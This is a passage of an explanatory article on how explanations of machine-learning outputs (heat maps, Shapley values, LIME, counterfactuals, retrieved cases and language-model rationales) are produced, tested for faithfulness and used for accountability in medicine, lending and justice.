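# Model explanations in high-stakes decisions: reliance, verification and accountability in medicine, finance and justice

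## What role do explanations play in high-stakes decisions?

Hospitals, lenders, courts and public authorities now make many decisions about people with the help of machine-learning models, which are programs trained on examples. Many of these systems supply an explanation along with the output, meaning information offered as the reason for that output. It may be a coloured map over an image, a list of factors or a few sentences of text. A doctor or loan officer uses the explanation to decide whether to follow the output. The patient or applicant may use it to understand the result and perhaps to object, and a court or an auditor may later treat it as evidence.

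A decision is high-stakes when a mistake can seriously harm someone's health, liberty or livelihood and is hard to undo. Reading a chest X-ray often qualifies, because it can be the first chance to catch lung cancer. In 2018, doctors found more than 65% of lung cancers only at stage 3 or 4, according to *The diagnostic tests* from NICE, the body that assesses medical technologies for England's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS performs over 7 million chest X-rays a year. Half of England's NHS trusts already have AI tools that help to read them, and the rest are due to follow by 2029, according to the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026).

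### One X-ray, from output to complaint

*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a public clinic in Singapore that, since January 2025, has run every chest X-ray through a commercial program, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, before a radiologist reports on it. The doctor who ordered the X-ray then sees a table of possible abnormalities and a heat map that marks regions of interest in colour on the image. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, a study of the same product, lists ten findings that the program checks for, including collapsed lung and fluid around the lung. The program gives each one a score from 0 to 100.

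A threshold determines whether the program classes a film as normal or abnormal. If the film is classed as normal, the doctor may look at it and send the patient home at once. The radiologist's report follows by the next day, another doctor checks it, and the clinic can call the patient back. If the film is classed as abnormal, the radiologist reports on it the same day. Doctors can override the routine in either case. Over ten weeks in 2025, the program classed 410 of 587 films as abnormal and 177 as normal.

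The clinic's team had chosen that threshold itself, lowering the cut-off from the default of 0.15 to 0.10 so that the program would miss fewer abnormal films. In the team's earlier test, the program flagged 93.2% of abnormal films at this setting, but also more than a quarter of normal ones. About nine of every hundred films it classed as normal were abnormal.

Kuang and colleagues interviewed twenty of the clinic's doctors. Some liked the heat map because it drew their attention to a single suspicious area. It helped less when it highlighted several areas at once, and one doctor said he then could not decide anything. When the program reported an abnormality, many preferred to wait for the radiologist because they had found that it reported too many.

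The software's output can be kept on record. *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis in detecting incidental lung nodules* reports that at a hospital that has used the same product since 2021, the software attaches its result to the original X-ray as a secondary file. Under the Royal College of Radiologists' draft guidance for the United Kingdom, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows* (2026), the software would send its marks to the image archive and its findings, as text, to the radiology department's information system. It would also send a declaration of the abnormalities it checked for and its error rates. Doctors may record less of their own judgment. *ECR: What's the follow-up when radiologists reject AI findings?* (Carey, 2026) reports that some participants at a European radiology congress in March 2026 worried that a recorded disagreement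 with the software could count against them.

A heat map is of little use to anybody if the program classes a film as normal, the doctor agrees, the radiologist also overlooks a small tumour, and the patient complains a year later. In the hospital that *Impact of AI-assisted CXR analysis* describes, the software draws a contour only where a score exceeds the threshold, so a film on which every score stays below it has no marks. In such a case the software offers no explanation for the missed finding, which is the error that patients have most reason to fear.

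### Why the calculation does not contain readable reasons

Lunit's program is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. It receives the image as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point. The first layer multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, and the last layer produces a score for each finding.

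A training procedure sets the network's weights. It compares the network's scores with labels that people have supplied, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developers of Lunit's program used 262,445 chest X-rays of adults, of which 115,766 were abnormal. The American College of Radiology accordingly defines an AI algorithm by the absence of explicit, pre-programmed rules. The algorithm instead infers the relation between input and output from the examples.

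A neural network that reads chest images contains no explicit rule that a white patch at the base of the lung suggests pneumonia. Its developer can print every weight and intermediate sum, but a modern network has a vast number of weights, each weight affects the scores for very different images, and no single number represents something a radiologist would recognise, such as a blurred border. With a short scoring table, the calculation also gives the reasons for the decision. For example, a patient might get two points for age and three for smoking, with five points leading to a scan. For a neural network, someone has to produce the reasons in an additional step, and there are several methods for doing so.

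### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation can be wrong even when the model's output is correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that researchers had often conflated: an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output, and plausible if it convinces people. For example, a text generator that learns from human-written explanations can sound like a person giving reasons, but those reasons are not guaranteed to match the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because legal consequences depend on it.

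Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by studying it more closely. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure only plausibility. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* (2026) reports on a Hyderabad study that compared four models' heat maps with regions radiologists had marked. MAIRA-2 did better on overlap, but the two radiologists who rated the maps rated MedGemma's higher. Both results reflect only agreement with doctors. A model that based its diagnosis on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the film could do well on either measure if its map highlighted the right part of the lung.

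In a Stanford preprint summarised in Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI*, researchers withheld the X-rays from systems built on leading AI models, and the systems still produced detailed explanations of what the images showed. The preprint had not passed peer review, but it offers an extreme example of detailed explanations that could not be faithful to a reading of the images, because the systems had no images to read.

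Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simple enough for a person to understand is an approximation, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this. A 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models.

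A decision can be wrong even when the explanation is faithful. One of the Singapore doctors gave the example of a patient recovering from pneumonia who comes back for a second X-ray. The program marks the affected area as abnormal because it does not compare the new film with the old one. The map may be faithful and the output correct, since there is still an abnormality, but it would be a mistake to treat the patient as though he were getting worse. A faithful explanation of a wrong output can still be very useful, for example if it shows the doctor that the program reacted to a fold of skin.

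### What accountability requires

People often hope that explanations will make AI accountable. Discussions of this hope usually start with a definition from public administration. Mark Bovens (2007), writing about the European Union in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted a concept narrow enough to establish whether an official or an agency is accountable at all. He describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a professional tribunal. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences need not be formal penalties, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only providing information.

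Under this definition, a heat map contributes very little to accountability. A doctor can use it to help explain what she did, but it does not oblige anyone to appear before a forum, the forum cannot question it, and it has no consequences for anybody. It also does not show the conduct that Bovens's actor accounts for, which in the Singapore case includes the choice of a threshold of 0.10, the doctor's decision to send the patient home and the radiologist's reading of the film.

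Bovens says much the same about transparency, which gives forums information they need but does not ensure that any particular forum examines it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) reports that proponents of his framework regard explainability as necessary but not sufficient for accountability. The definition of accountability implies that explainability is not sufficient, but it is less clear that it is necessary. A tribunal needs an explanation of the doctor's conduct, but it might be able to judge that conduct from error rates and records, without knowing what the network computed.

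Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a similar definition with the AI itself as the actor, and finds that in too many cases nobody can question today's AI, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. The Singapore doctors had also noticed that they can talk a case through with a radiologist but not with the program. A language model that answers follow-up questions would fill part of this gap, but a bad judgement would still have no consequences for it. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (2026) therefore assigns the obligations to institutions, with different duties for the manufacturer, the organisation that uses the device and the regulator.

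This leaves what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which outsiders struggle to establish who should answer for a result that many people contributed to. A forum can hold the organisation to account as a whole, or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as disciplinary tribunals do with physicians. Under the draft from the Royal College of Radiologists, the radiologist keeps medicolegal responsibility for reading the image, whether or not AI has played a part. But the radiologist may not have bought the software or set its threshold. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026), a review of research on AI in hospitals, cites a case in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lung, yet it remained unclear who answered for 12 missed diagnoses. According to the review, people conflate legal liability, clinicians'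 duties, hospital governance and the vendor's obligations. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, similarly distinguishes legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight.

### Three users with different needs

Bovens observes that different forums ask for different information and judge it by different criteria. The same is true of people who receive a model's explanation, and the table lists what each of them needs.

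| User | What the person has to settle | What the explanation must offer | In the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Whether to follow this output now | Something quick to check against other evidence | A marked region that the doctor can inspect on the film |
| Affected person | What happened, and whether to object | Reasons in ordinary language, specific to the case | Why the clinic saw no need for further tests |
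| Reviewer | Whether the people and organisations involved acted properly | A faithful account, preserved together with the circumstances | The stored output, software version and threshold, and what the doctor saw and did |

The decision-maker has little time. One doctor in Singapore estimated that he saw forty-odd patients in a day and ordered perhaps two chest X-rays among them. For him, an explanation is worth having if it helps him verify the output, meaning check it against evidence that does not come from the model.

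People affected by a decision often never see the explanation that the decision-maker saw, and most of them would not understand a heat map well, so they depend on somebody who can explain it in plain terms. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes an employee who was denied a promotion with the help of an algorithm and who may be entitled to an explanation from the human resources department. The paper also argues that a person has not achieved accountability if she delegates a decision to a system that she does not understand well enough to explain or justify the result, however willing she is to discuss it.

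Someone who reviews a decision afterwards needs more than the explanation. According to NICE, the chest X-ray programs in clinical use have fixed algorithms that do not adapt to the data they process. A reviewer should therefore be able to run the same image through the same software again, but only if the hospital has recorded the version and settings.

An explanation can serve one of these users well and fail another. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its output. It highlights random meaningful words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using the system would make better decisions, because the highlights would help them tell correct outputs from wrong ones. But a reviewer who took the highlights as evidence of how the model reached its output would be wrong every time.

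The person presenting an explanation also has interests. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that people explain things to learn, check, teach, assign blame, justify themselves or persuade others, and it treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer. A hospital facing a complaint has good reason to present whichever explanation looks most convincing, and a tribunal cannot tell from how convincing it looks whether it is faithful.

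## How are explanations of a neural network produced?

Most methods of explaining a neural network are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after the network has produced its output. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the rise of such methods to a 2016 programme of DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, and to the data protection law that the EU adopted in the same year. Common methods mark regions of an image, divide a score among the inputs, imitate the network with a simpler model, search for a change that would reverse the result, retrieve similar cases or generate text. All of them have settings that the person producing the explanation can choose. Even in a credit model with only two inputs, those choices can change the main reason given for a refusal.

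### Heat maps with Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a way to draw heat maps for convolutional networks, a kind of network that developers often use for images. Such a network slides many small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Grad-CAM normally uses the last layer that has such grids. Its filters pick out fairly complex patterns, such as parts of an object, and its grids still preserve the position of each pattern, which later layers discard. The procedure has five steps:

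1. The user picks one output, such as the score for pneumonia.
2. For every cell of every feature map, the software calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each feature map. The average becomes that map's weight.
4. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell and sets negative totals to zero.
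5. It enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and colours it.

The heat map is ReLU(α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …), where A₁, A₂, … are the feature maps, α₁, α₂, … are their weights, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. If two feature maps have weights 2 and −1, a cell with the values 3 and 1 gets 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 and shows up in colour. A cell with the values 1 and 4 gets 2·1 − 1·4 = −2, which ReLU sets to zero, so it stays blank.

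The finished map shows roughly where the patterns that raised the chosen score were, but not what they were. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this for a photograph of a cat. The map covers the cat, but it remains unclear why the network chose "tiger cat", and they had to combine the map with a finer method to bring out the stripes. A red patch over the lower lung could likewise reflect a blurred border, a rib or a tube. The map is also coarse. Two of the networks in the paper have grids of 14 by 14 cells, so on a chest film 40 cm wide each cell would be nearly 3 cm across. Because step 4 removes negative totals, a region that counted against pneumonia looks the same as one that made no difference.

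Whoever makes the map chooses which output it explains, which layer it comes from and how it is coloured. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" highlight different animals, so a program that checks for ten findings could draw ten maps of one X-ray. Maps from earlier layers distinguish less well between outputs. Colouring also needs a cut-off. When Selvaraju and colleagues turned their maps into boxes, they discarded everything below 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest remaining area. If the software scales the colours to each map's maximum, the hottest spot is bright red even when the score is low.

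Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internal values, which a hospital that has bought a finished product may not have. Someone without that access can cover one patch of the image at a time, run the network again and record how far the score falls. In the cat and dog example, this method highlighted regions very similar to Grad-CAM's, but it takes far more computation because the network must run once for every patch.

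### Dividing a score with Shapley values

A lender's model usually receives a row of facts about the applicant instead of an image, and a feature attribution usually assigns a number to each fact. Many lenders and fraud-detection firms calculate these numbers with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost among the people who share a service. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted the rule to machine learning under the name SHAP.

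A very small network shows how the calculation works. It gives an applicant risk points by the formula

f = 20a + 10b + 30·ReLU(a + b − 1)

where a is 1 if the applicant has high debt and b is 1 if he has missed a payment, and both are otherwise 0. The last term adds 30 points only if both are true. The lender refuses anyone with 40 points or more.

| High debt | Missed payment | Risk points | Decision |
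|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | Approve |
| Yes | No | 20 | Approve |
| No | Yes | 10 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | 60 | Refuse |

An applicant with high debt and a missed payment scores 60. Starting from an applicant with neither, the number of points the debt adds depends on which fact comes first. If the debt comes first, it adds 20 points and the missed payment adds 40. If the missed payment comes first, it adds 10 and the debt adds 50. The Shapley value is the average of what a fact adds over all orders, so the debt gets (20 + 50)/2 = 35 points and the missed payment gets (40 + 10)/2 = 25.

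For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is the change in the score when i joins the group.

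Lundberg and Lee justify this rule by proving that only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the score being explained, counting from a base value. An absent input must get a share of zero. An input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the proof assumes v(S) is known, and a network cannot calculate a score with an input left blank, so somebody has to decide what to put in its place.

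In the calculation above, the replacement values came from a reference person without high debt or a missed payment. Suppose the lender instead picks a reference person who has high debt but never missed a payment, perhaps because most of its customers are like that. This person scores 20, which leaves 40 points to divide. Replacing the reference person's debt with the applicant's doesn't change the score, since both are high, so the debt gets 0 points and the missed payment gets all 40. The main reason given for the refusal has changed from debt to the missed payment, although the applicant, the network and the decision are the same.

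The lender can also average over many reference people, a method described in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019). The result then depends less on any one person, but it depends on who is in the group. If some of the reference people have high debt alone and the rest have neither factor, the missed payment becomes the main reason once more than a fifth have high debt. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the reference values strongly influence the shares and that the criteria for choosing them can be unclear. If a model codes one gender as 0 and the other as 1, setting every reference value to zero, though it may look neutral, means that gender never gets a share for anyone coded 0.

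Another option is to fill in an absent input with values typical of people who resemble the applicant on the inputs already present. This avoids unrealistic combinations, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years of employment. However, an input the model does not use can then get a share because it tends to occur with one the model does use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple model of diabetes progression in which seven of ten inputs had no effect, and this method still gave shares to the unused inputs. A lender that had kept gender out of its formula could therefore find gender among the reasons. With a fixed reference person, an unused input always gets zero, so that version is better for finding out what the model calculated. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions that differ only in how they represent an absent input.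 The versions fell into families that ranked the inputs differently.

Even with a fixed reference person, the shares depend on which output is being explained. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important input, and even whether an input counted for or against the result, could differ between a model's probability and the accept-or-reject decision based on it. In the credit example, suppose the lender explains the decision, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Compared with a person who has neither factor, debt and the missed payment each get half, because neither alone would have led to a refusal. Debt had the larger share when the explanation was in points.

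The formula requires the score for every possible group of inputs. Two inputs form four groups, but twenty form more than a million, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a second model to predict the shares within milliseconds, as a fraud department might need. When absent inputs were set to zero, the second model picked the same top input as a slow, careful estimate about 90% of the time on average. The two agreed only 53% of the time when the reference values came from counterfactual examples.

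Shapley shares divide the gap between one score and a reference score. They do not measure how the applicant's score would change if he changed something. The missed payment has a share of 25 points when the reference is a person with neither factor, but the applicant's score would fall by 40 points without it. The shares also do not show that debt causes default, because they describe only the model.

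### Imitating the network near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains an output with a local surrogate model, a simple model that approximates the complicated one for inputs close to a single case. In the paper's example, a model classifies a patient as having flu, and the doctor sees a short list in which sneezing and headache count for flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

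The software begins by dividing the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It removes parts at random, thousands of times if necessary, and runs the original model on each altered version. Then it fits a formula that adds up a weight for each part, giving the versions closest to the original the most influence. The formula may contain only a few parts, and their weights are the explanation. In mathematical terms, the software looks for the simple model g that minimises

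Σ π(z) · [ f(z) − g(z) ]²

where z runs over the altered versions, f(z) is the original model's output and π(z) gives less influence to versions further from the original. Since the software needs only inputs and outputs, LIME works on any model that someone is able to run.

The credit example has only four possible versions. If all four count equally, the best formula is −7.5 + 35a + 25b. Its weights, 35 and 25, match the Shapley shares against a person with neither factor. This always happens with two inputs, but not always with more. If the distance setting is so strict that the version with neither debt nor a missed payment hardly counts, the best formula becomes −30 + 50a + 40b. This formula is exact for the applicant and for anyone who differs from him in one respect, but it gives −30 points for a person with neither factor, where the network gives 0.

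LIME therefore describes how the model behaves near this case, and the maker of the explanation has to decide how near. The maker also decides which parts the explanation can mention and how many it lists. With a limit of one, the applicant would hear only about his debt. Some behaviour cannot be expressed in terms of the chosen parts. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no list of image patches can explain because the tint covers the whole image.

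A surrogate can also fit badly. The formula with equal weights gives the refused applicant 52.5 points, while the network gave him 60. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for this kind of mismatch, which they attribute to its rules of thumb for weighting the altered versions. They derive other weights with which the same fitting procedure yields Shapley values, and the surrogate's total for the applicant then always matches the network's score. Afroogh and colleagues argue that any surrogate is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if it matched the original completely, people could read the original and would not need a surrogate. This seems too strong for a small model, because anyone can measure the gap of 7.5 points. Ribeiro and colleagues propose to report how well the surrogate fits the altered versions. For an image with thousands of pixels, though, the software can try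 only a tiny sample of the possible versions.

LIME has been useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted messages into Christianity and atheism and correctly classified 94% of messages outside its training data. LIME's explanation listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer can investigate such a finding and repair the data, but an applicant who receives a list of weights usually has no access to the model or the training data.

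### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the input that would have led to a different result, without describing the network's inner workings. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who is refused a loan and told that he would have got it had his income been £45,000 and all other inputs the same. Applicants can understand such an explanation without knowing anything about neural networks.

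Wachter and colleagues treat the explanation as a search. The network's weights stay fixed, and the software alters the inputs until the output is close enough to the desired one, while keeping the altered person x′ as similar as possible to the real person x. It minimises

λ · [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the two people. The software repeats the search with larger and larger values of λ, so that missing the desired output costs more and more, until it finds an x′ that comes close enough.

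Somebody has to define distance, because £1,000 of income and one missed payment have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs. They show how much the definition matters using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. For one Black student with a previous average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, they searched for changes that would raise her predicted grade to the class average. They ran the search with two definitions of distance, and both results changed her race to white. When the distance ignored how widely each input varies, the search also raised her previous average to 5.3, which is above the usual maximum of 4, and hardly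 changed her exam score. Accounting for that variation gave an average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4 instead.

That last change is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But race may have influenced the decision even if a counterfactual explanation leaves it unchanged, because each explanation describes only one way to get a different result.

The refused applicant from the credit example would have been approved with either of two equally small changes. He would score 20 without the missed payment and 10 without the high debt, and the lender approves both scores. The lender can therefore truthfully write "you would have got the loan if you had not missed a payment" or "you would have got the loan if your debt had been lower". The network provides no basis for preferring either sentence, so someone at the lender or its software supplier chooses, either directly or by deciding that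 one input is harder to change than the other.

Which explanation the lender gives matters to the applicant. He may be able to pay off some debt, but he cannot undo a missed payment. If his file lists the missed payment by mistake, however, only the explanation that mentions it will alert him. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several counterfactual explanations, and this lender could give both. With dozens of inputs, there may be hundreds of explanations, and the lender then has to select some.

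The change described in a counterfactual explanation may not work in future, because the lender may replace the model before the applicant reapplies. Changing one input also often changes others. For example, someone who takes a new job to increase his income will have spent less time with his current employer.

Counterfactual explanations are much harder to use on images. Researchers who try to fool image classifiers use nearly the same search, and they often find changes so small that people can barely see them. Slightly changing the brightness of thousands of scattered points in an X-ray might change its score, but it would not give a doctor a reason for the score. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought that the method needed more research before anyone could rely on it for images.

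### Retrieving similar cases

Software can explain its output by showing earlier cases next to the new one, much as doctors often compare a patient with others they have treated. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, cite a survey in which this method and Grad-CAM were the two most common explanations in dermatology. They used both, along with written rationales, to explain their own skin-disease classifiers' output.

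The retrieval step compared the new photograph's embedding with those of the training images. An embedding is the list of numbers into which the classifier converts a photograph before producing a diagnosis. The comparison used cosine distance, which measures how much two embeddings differ in direction. The user then saw three of the closest images, two from patients with a similar skin tone and one from a patient with a different skin tone. All three had the same diagnosis that the classifier had given the new photograph.

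Such images show what the classifier treats as similar, and the doctor can compare them with the patient's skin. They do not show why the classifier treats them as similar, which might be the shape of the mole or the lighting of the photograph. They also do not prove that these training images influenced the output. The restriction to one diagnosis matters most when the classifier is wrong. If it mistakes a harmless mole for melanoma, the doctor sees three melanomas, even if the most similar image in the collection is a harmless mole. A designer could instead show the closest images regardless of diagnosis, which would sometimes reveal that the case is doubtful. Designers also choose the collection, the measure of distance and the number of images.

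### Written rationales

Reasons in ordinary language can come from very different procedures. In the fraud-detection system that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied, analysts saw short written reasons that the software derived from the Shapley shares. These reasons depend on the settings of the Shapley calculation, but a reader can trace them back to it. A rationale written by a language model may not be traceable to any such calculation.

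Xu and colleagues sent their classifier's diagnosis to GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, and asked it only to explain that diagnosis, even when the diagnosis was wrong. GPT-4V did not receive the classifier's weights or the values in its layers. In one case, the classifier mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V justified this diagnosis by writing, "The shape of one half does not match the other half".

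A language model can do this because it has learned from a large amount of text how people continue a sentence, including how doctors justify a diagnosis. Textbooks describe melanoma by asymmetry, irregular borders, several colours and a large diameter. If a request contains the word "melanoma" and a photograph, the model is likely to continue with a paragraph about those signs. Xu and colleagues found that the rationales rarely included invented signs. More often they included signs that were only partly present or hard to make out, so a wrong diagnosis could get a convincing justification without any plainly false statement.

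Similarly, given the loan applicant's file and the word "refused", a language model could write that his high debt leaves little room for further repayments, or produce an equally good paragraph about the missed payment. If the file also mentioned that he had recently changed jobs, the text might cite that, even though the network has no input for employment. A reader could not tell from the wording which of these reasons had affected the score.

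The situation is less clear when the language model explains its own decision, in what Afroogh and colleagues call a self-explanation. The same network produces the decision and the explanation, so the explanation could reflect some of the calculation behind the decision. But the network generates the explanation like any other text, by calculating likely next words, so it takes separate tests to find out whether the explanation is faithful.

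A written rationale is therefore best understood as a possible argument for the output. It can point a doctor to signs worth checking on the patient's skin, but it does not show which signs the classifier used. Whoever produces the rationale chooses the language model, the information it receives and the wording of the request. Xu and colleagues wrote different requests for doctors and for the general public, and they acknowledge that their wording may have made the answers sound more confident. They generated each rationale once and used it unchanged. A company could instead generate ten and send the applicant the one that reads best.

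## Do explanations show what the model actually did?

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the model, its inputs or its training data and observing the effect, because inspecting the explanation can't settle the question. They replace a network's weights with random numbers, remove the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, or train a network on images that contain a cue they have planted. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, sets a demanding standard for heat maps, which should identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Tests have shown that several methods fall well short of this standard, but passing a test rules out only one kind of failure.

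### Randomising the weights

A network's weights hold what it has learned. If replacing the weights with random numbers doesn't change a heat map, the map cannot depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this as a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ("saliency map" is another name for a heat map). They randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting maps with those from normally trained networks.

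Grad-CAM's maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a method that draws fine outlines, produced practically the same picture however much of the network was randomised. Selvaraju and colleagues had combined it with Grad-CAM to bring out the stripes of the "tiger cat" in the previous section, and that combination failed too. The stripes are in the photograph, but a network with random weights would probably have produced a picture with the same stripes.

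Adebayo and colleagues also compared some of the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without a network or training, and found them very similar. With two other methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, even though the map no longer matched the original on which pixels counted for the output and which against it. A doctor who saw such a map would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong with it.

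A method can also fail because the test images are too simple. If a photograph contains one object, almost any map will trace that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, and networks that had learned to recognise only one of them. Guided Backpropagation then passed the test. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. The result therefore depends on the task and images as well as the method. Passing also proves little, because a map that scattered colour at random whenever the weights changed would pass too.

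A hospital would therefore need results for its own kind of images, and medical researchers have begun to produce them. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) applies the test to 200 chest X-rays and two kinds of network, randomising the final layer and then the block before it. In mammography, *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) adds a control similar to the edge detector. This control is a map that marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings, and it uses no classifier. If a heat map does worse on dense breasts, the control shows how much of the gap could come from the image alone.

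### Removing what the explanation names

If high debt was the main reason for a refusal, removing it should change the score more than removing anything else. In the credit example, the refused applicant's score falls by 50 points without the debt and by 40 without the missed payment, so an explanation that lists debt first passes this test. For an image, the software removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how quickly the score falls. It can also start from a blank image, add the pixels back and record how quickly the score rises.

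Testing an explanation by removing an input runs into the same difficulty as Shapley values, because someone has to choose what replaces that input. If the tester replaces the applicant's debt with that of a typical customer who also has high debt, the test favours an explanation that names the missed payment. If the lender used the same typical customer to compute its explanation, the test only repeats the lender's choice. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods in such tests depends heavily on the replacement.

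With images, a crude replacement can spoil the test. A network trained only on whole X-rays may give a strange score to one with a patch blacked out, whatever the patch covered. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes how Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this by retraining the network on images without the highly ranked pixels. Several explanation methods then did little better than a random ranking. But the retrained network is not the one that made the decision, so this result is hard to apply to a particular case.

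The mammography study uses a gentler replacement called ROAD, which fills the gaps with values interpolated from neighbouring pixels. The study removes between 1% and 20% of the breast pixels in the image, once starting with the highest-ranked and once with the lowest-ranked. Removing the highest-ranked pixels first should lower the score more if the map is faithful, but the order should make no difference if the map is uninformative.

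The same study separately tests whether the classifier uses the tumour or other lesion at all. The software fills in the lesion with surrounding tissue and compares the drop in the score with the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If the lesion affects the score no more than those regions do, a faithful map would have to mark something else. A radiologist would then think the map was wrong when it was correctly showing that the classifier was unreliable.

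*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applies three checks to the maps for chest X-rays. The first compares the maps' overlap with marked findings against their overlap with shifted or random boxes. The second compares the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. The third covers 256 patches of each image one at a time to see whether the highlighted ones affect the output. Every medical vision-language model in the study (a model that takes both images and text) failed at least one check. Classifiers trained specifically on chest X-rays passed all three, which is encouraging for the kind of program the Singapore clinic uses but isn't evidence about that product. The failures also need careful interpretation, because the overlap checks measure agreement with doctors and only the third check directly tests whether the highlighted regions affected the model's output.

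### Planting a cue

Developers often want to know whether a network has learned a shortcut, such as recognising a hospital's stamp instead of a disease. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heat maps can reveal this. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so it didn't help to tell them apart. The third had no watermarks.

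The networks trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Given one dog and one cat from similar images, they rated the dog as more dog-like about 92% of the time. This fell to 79% when the watermark appeared equally often on both animals. Heat maps that reveal shortcuts should therefore emphasise the watermark much more for these networks than for the others.

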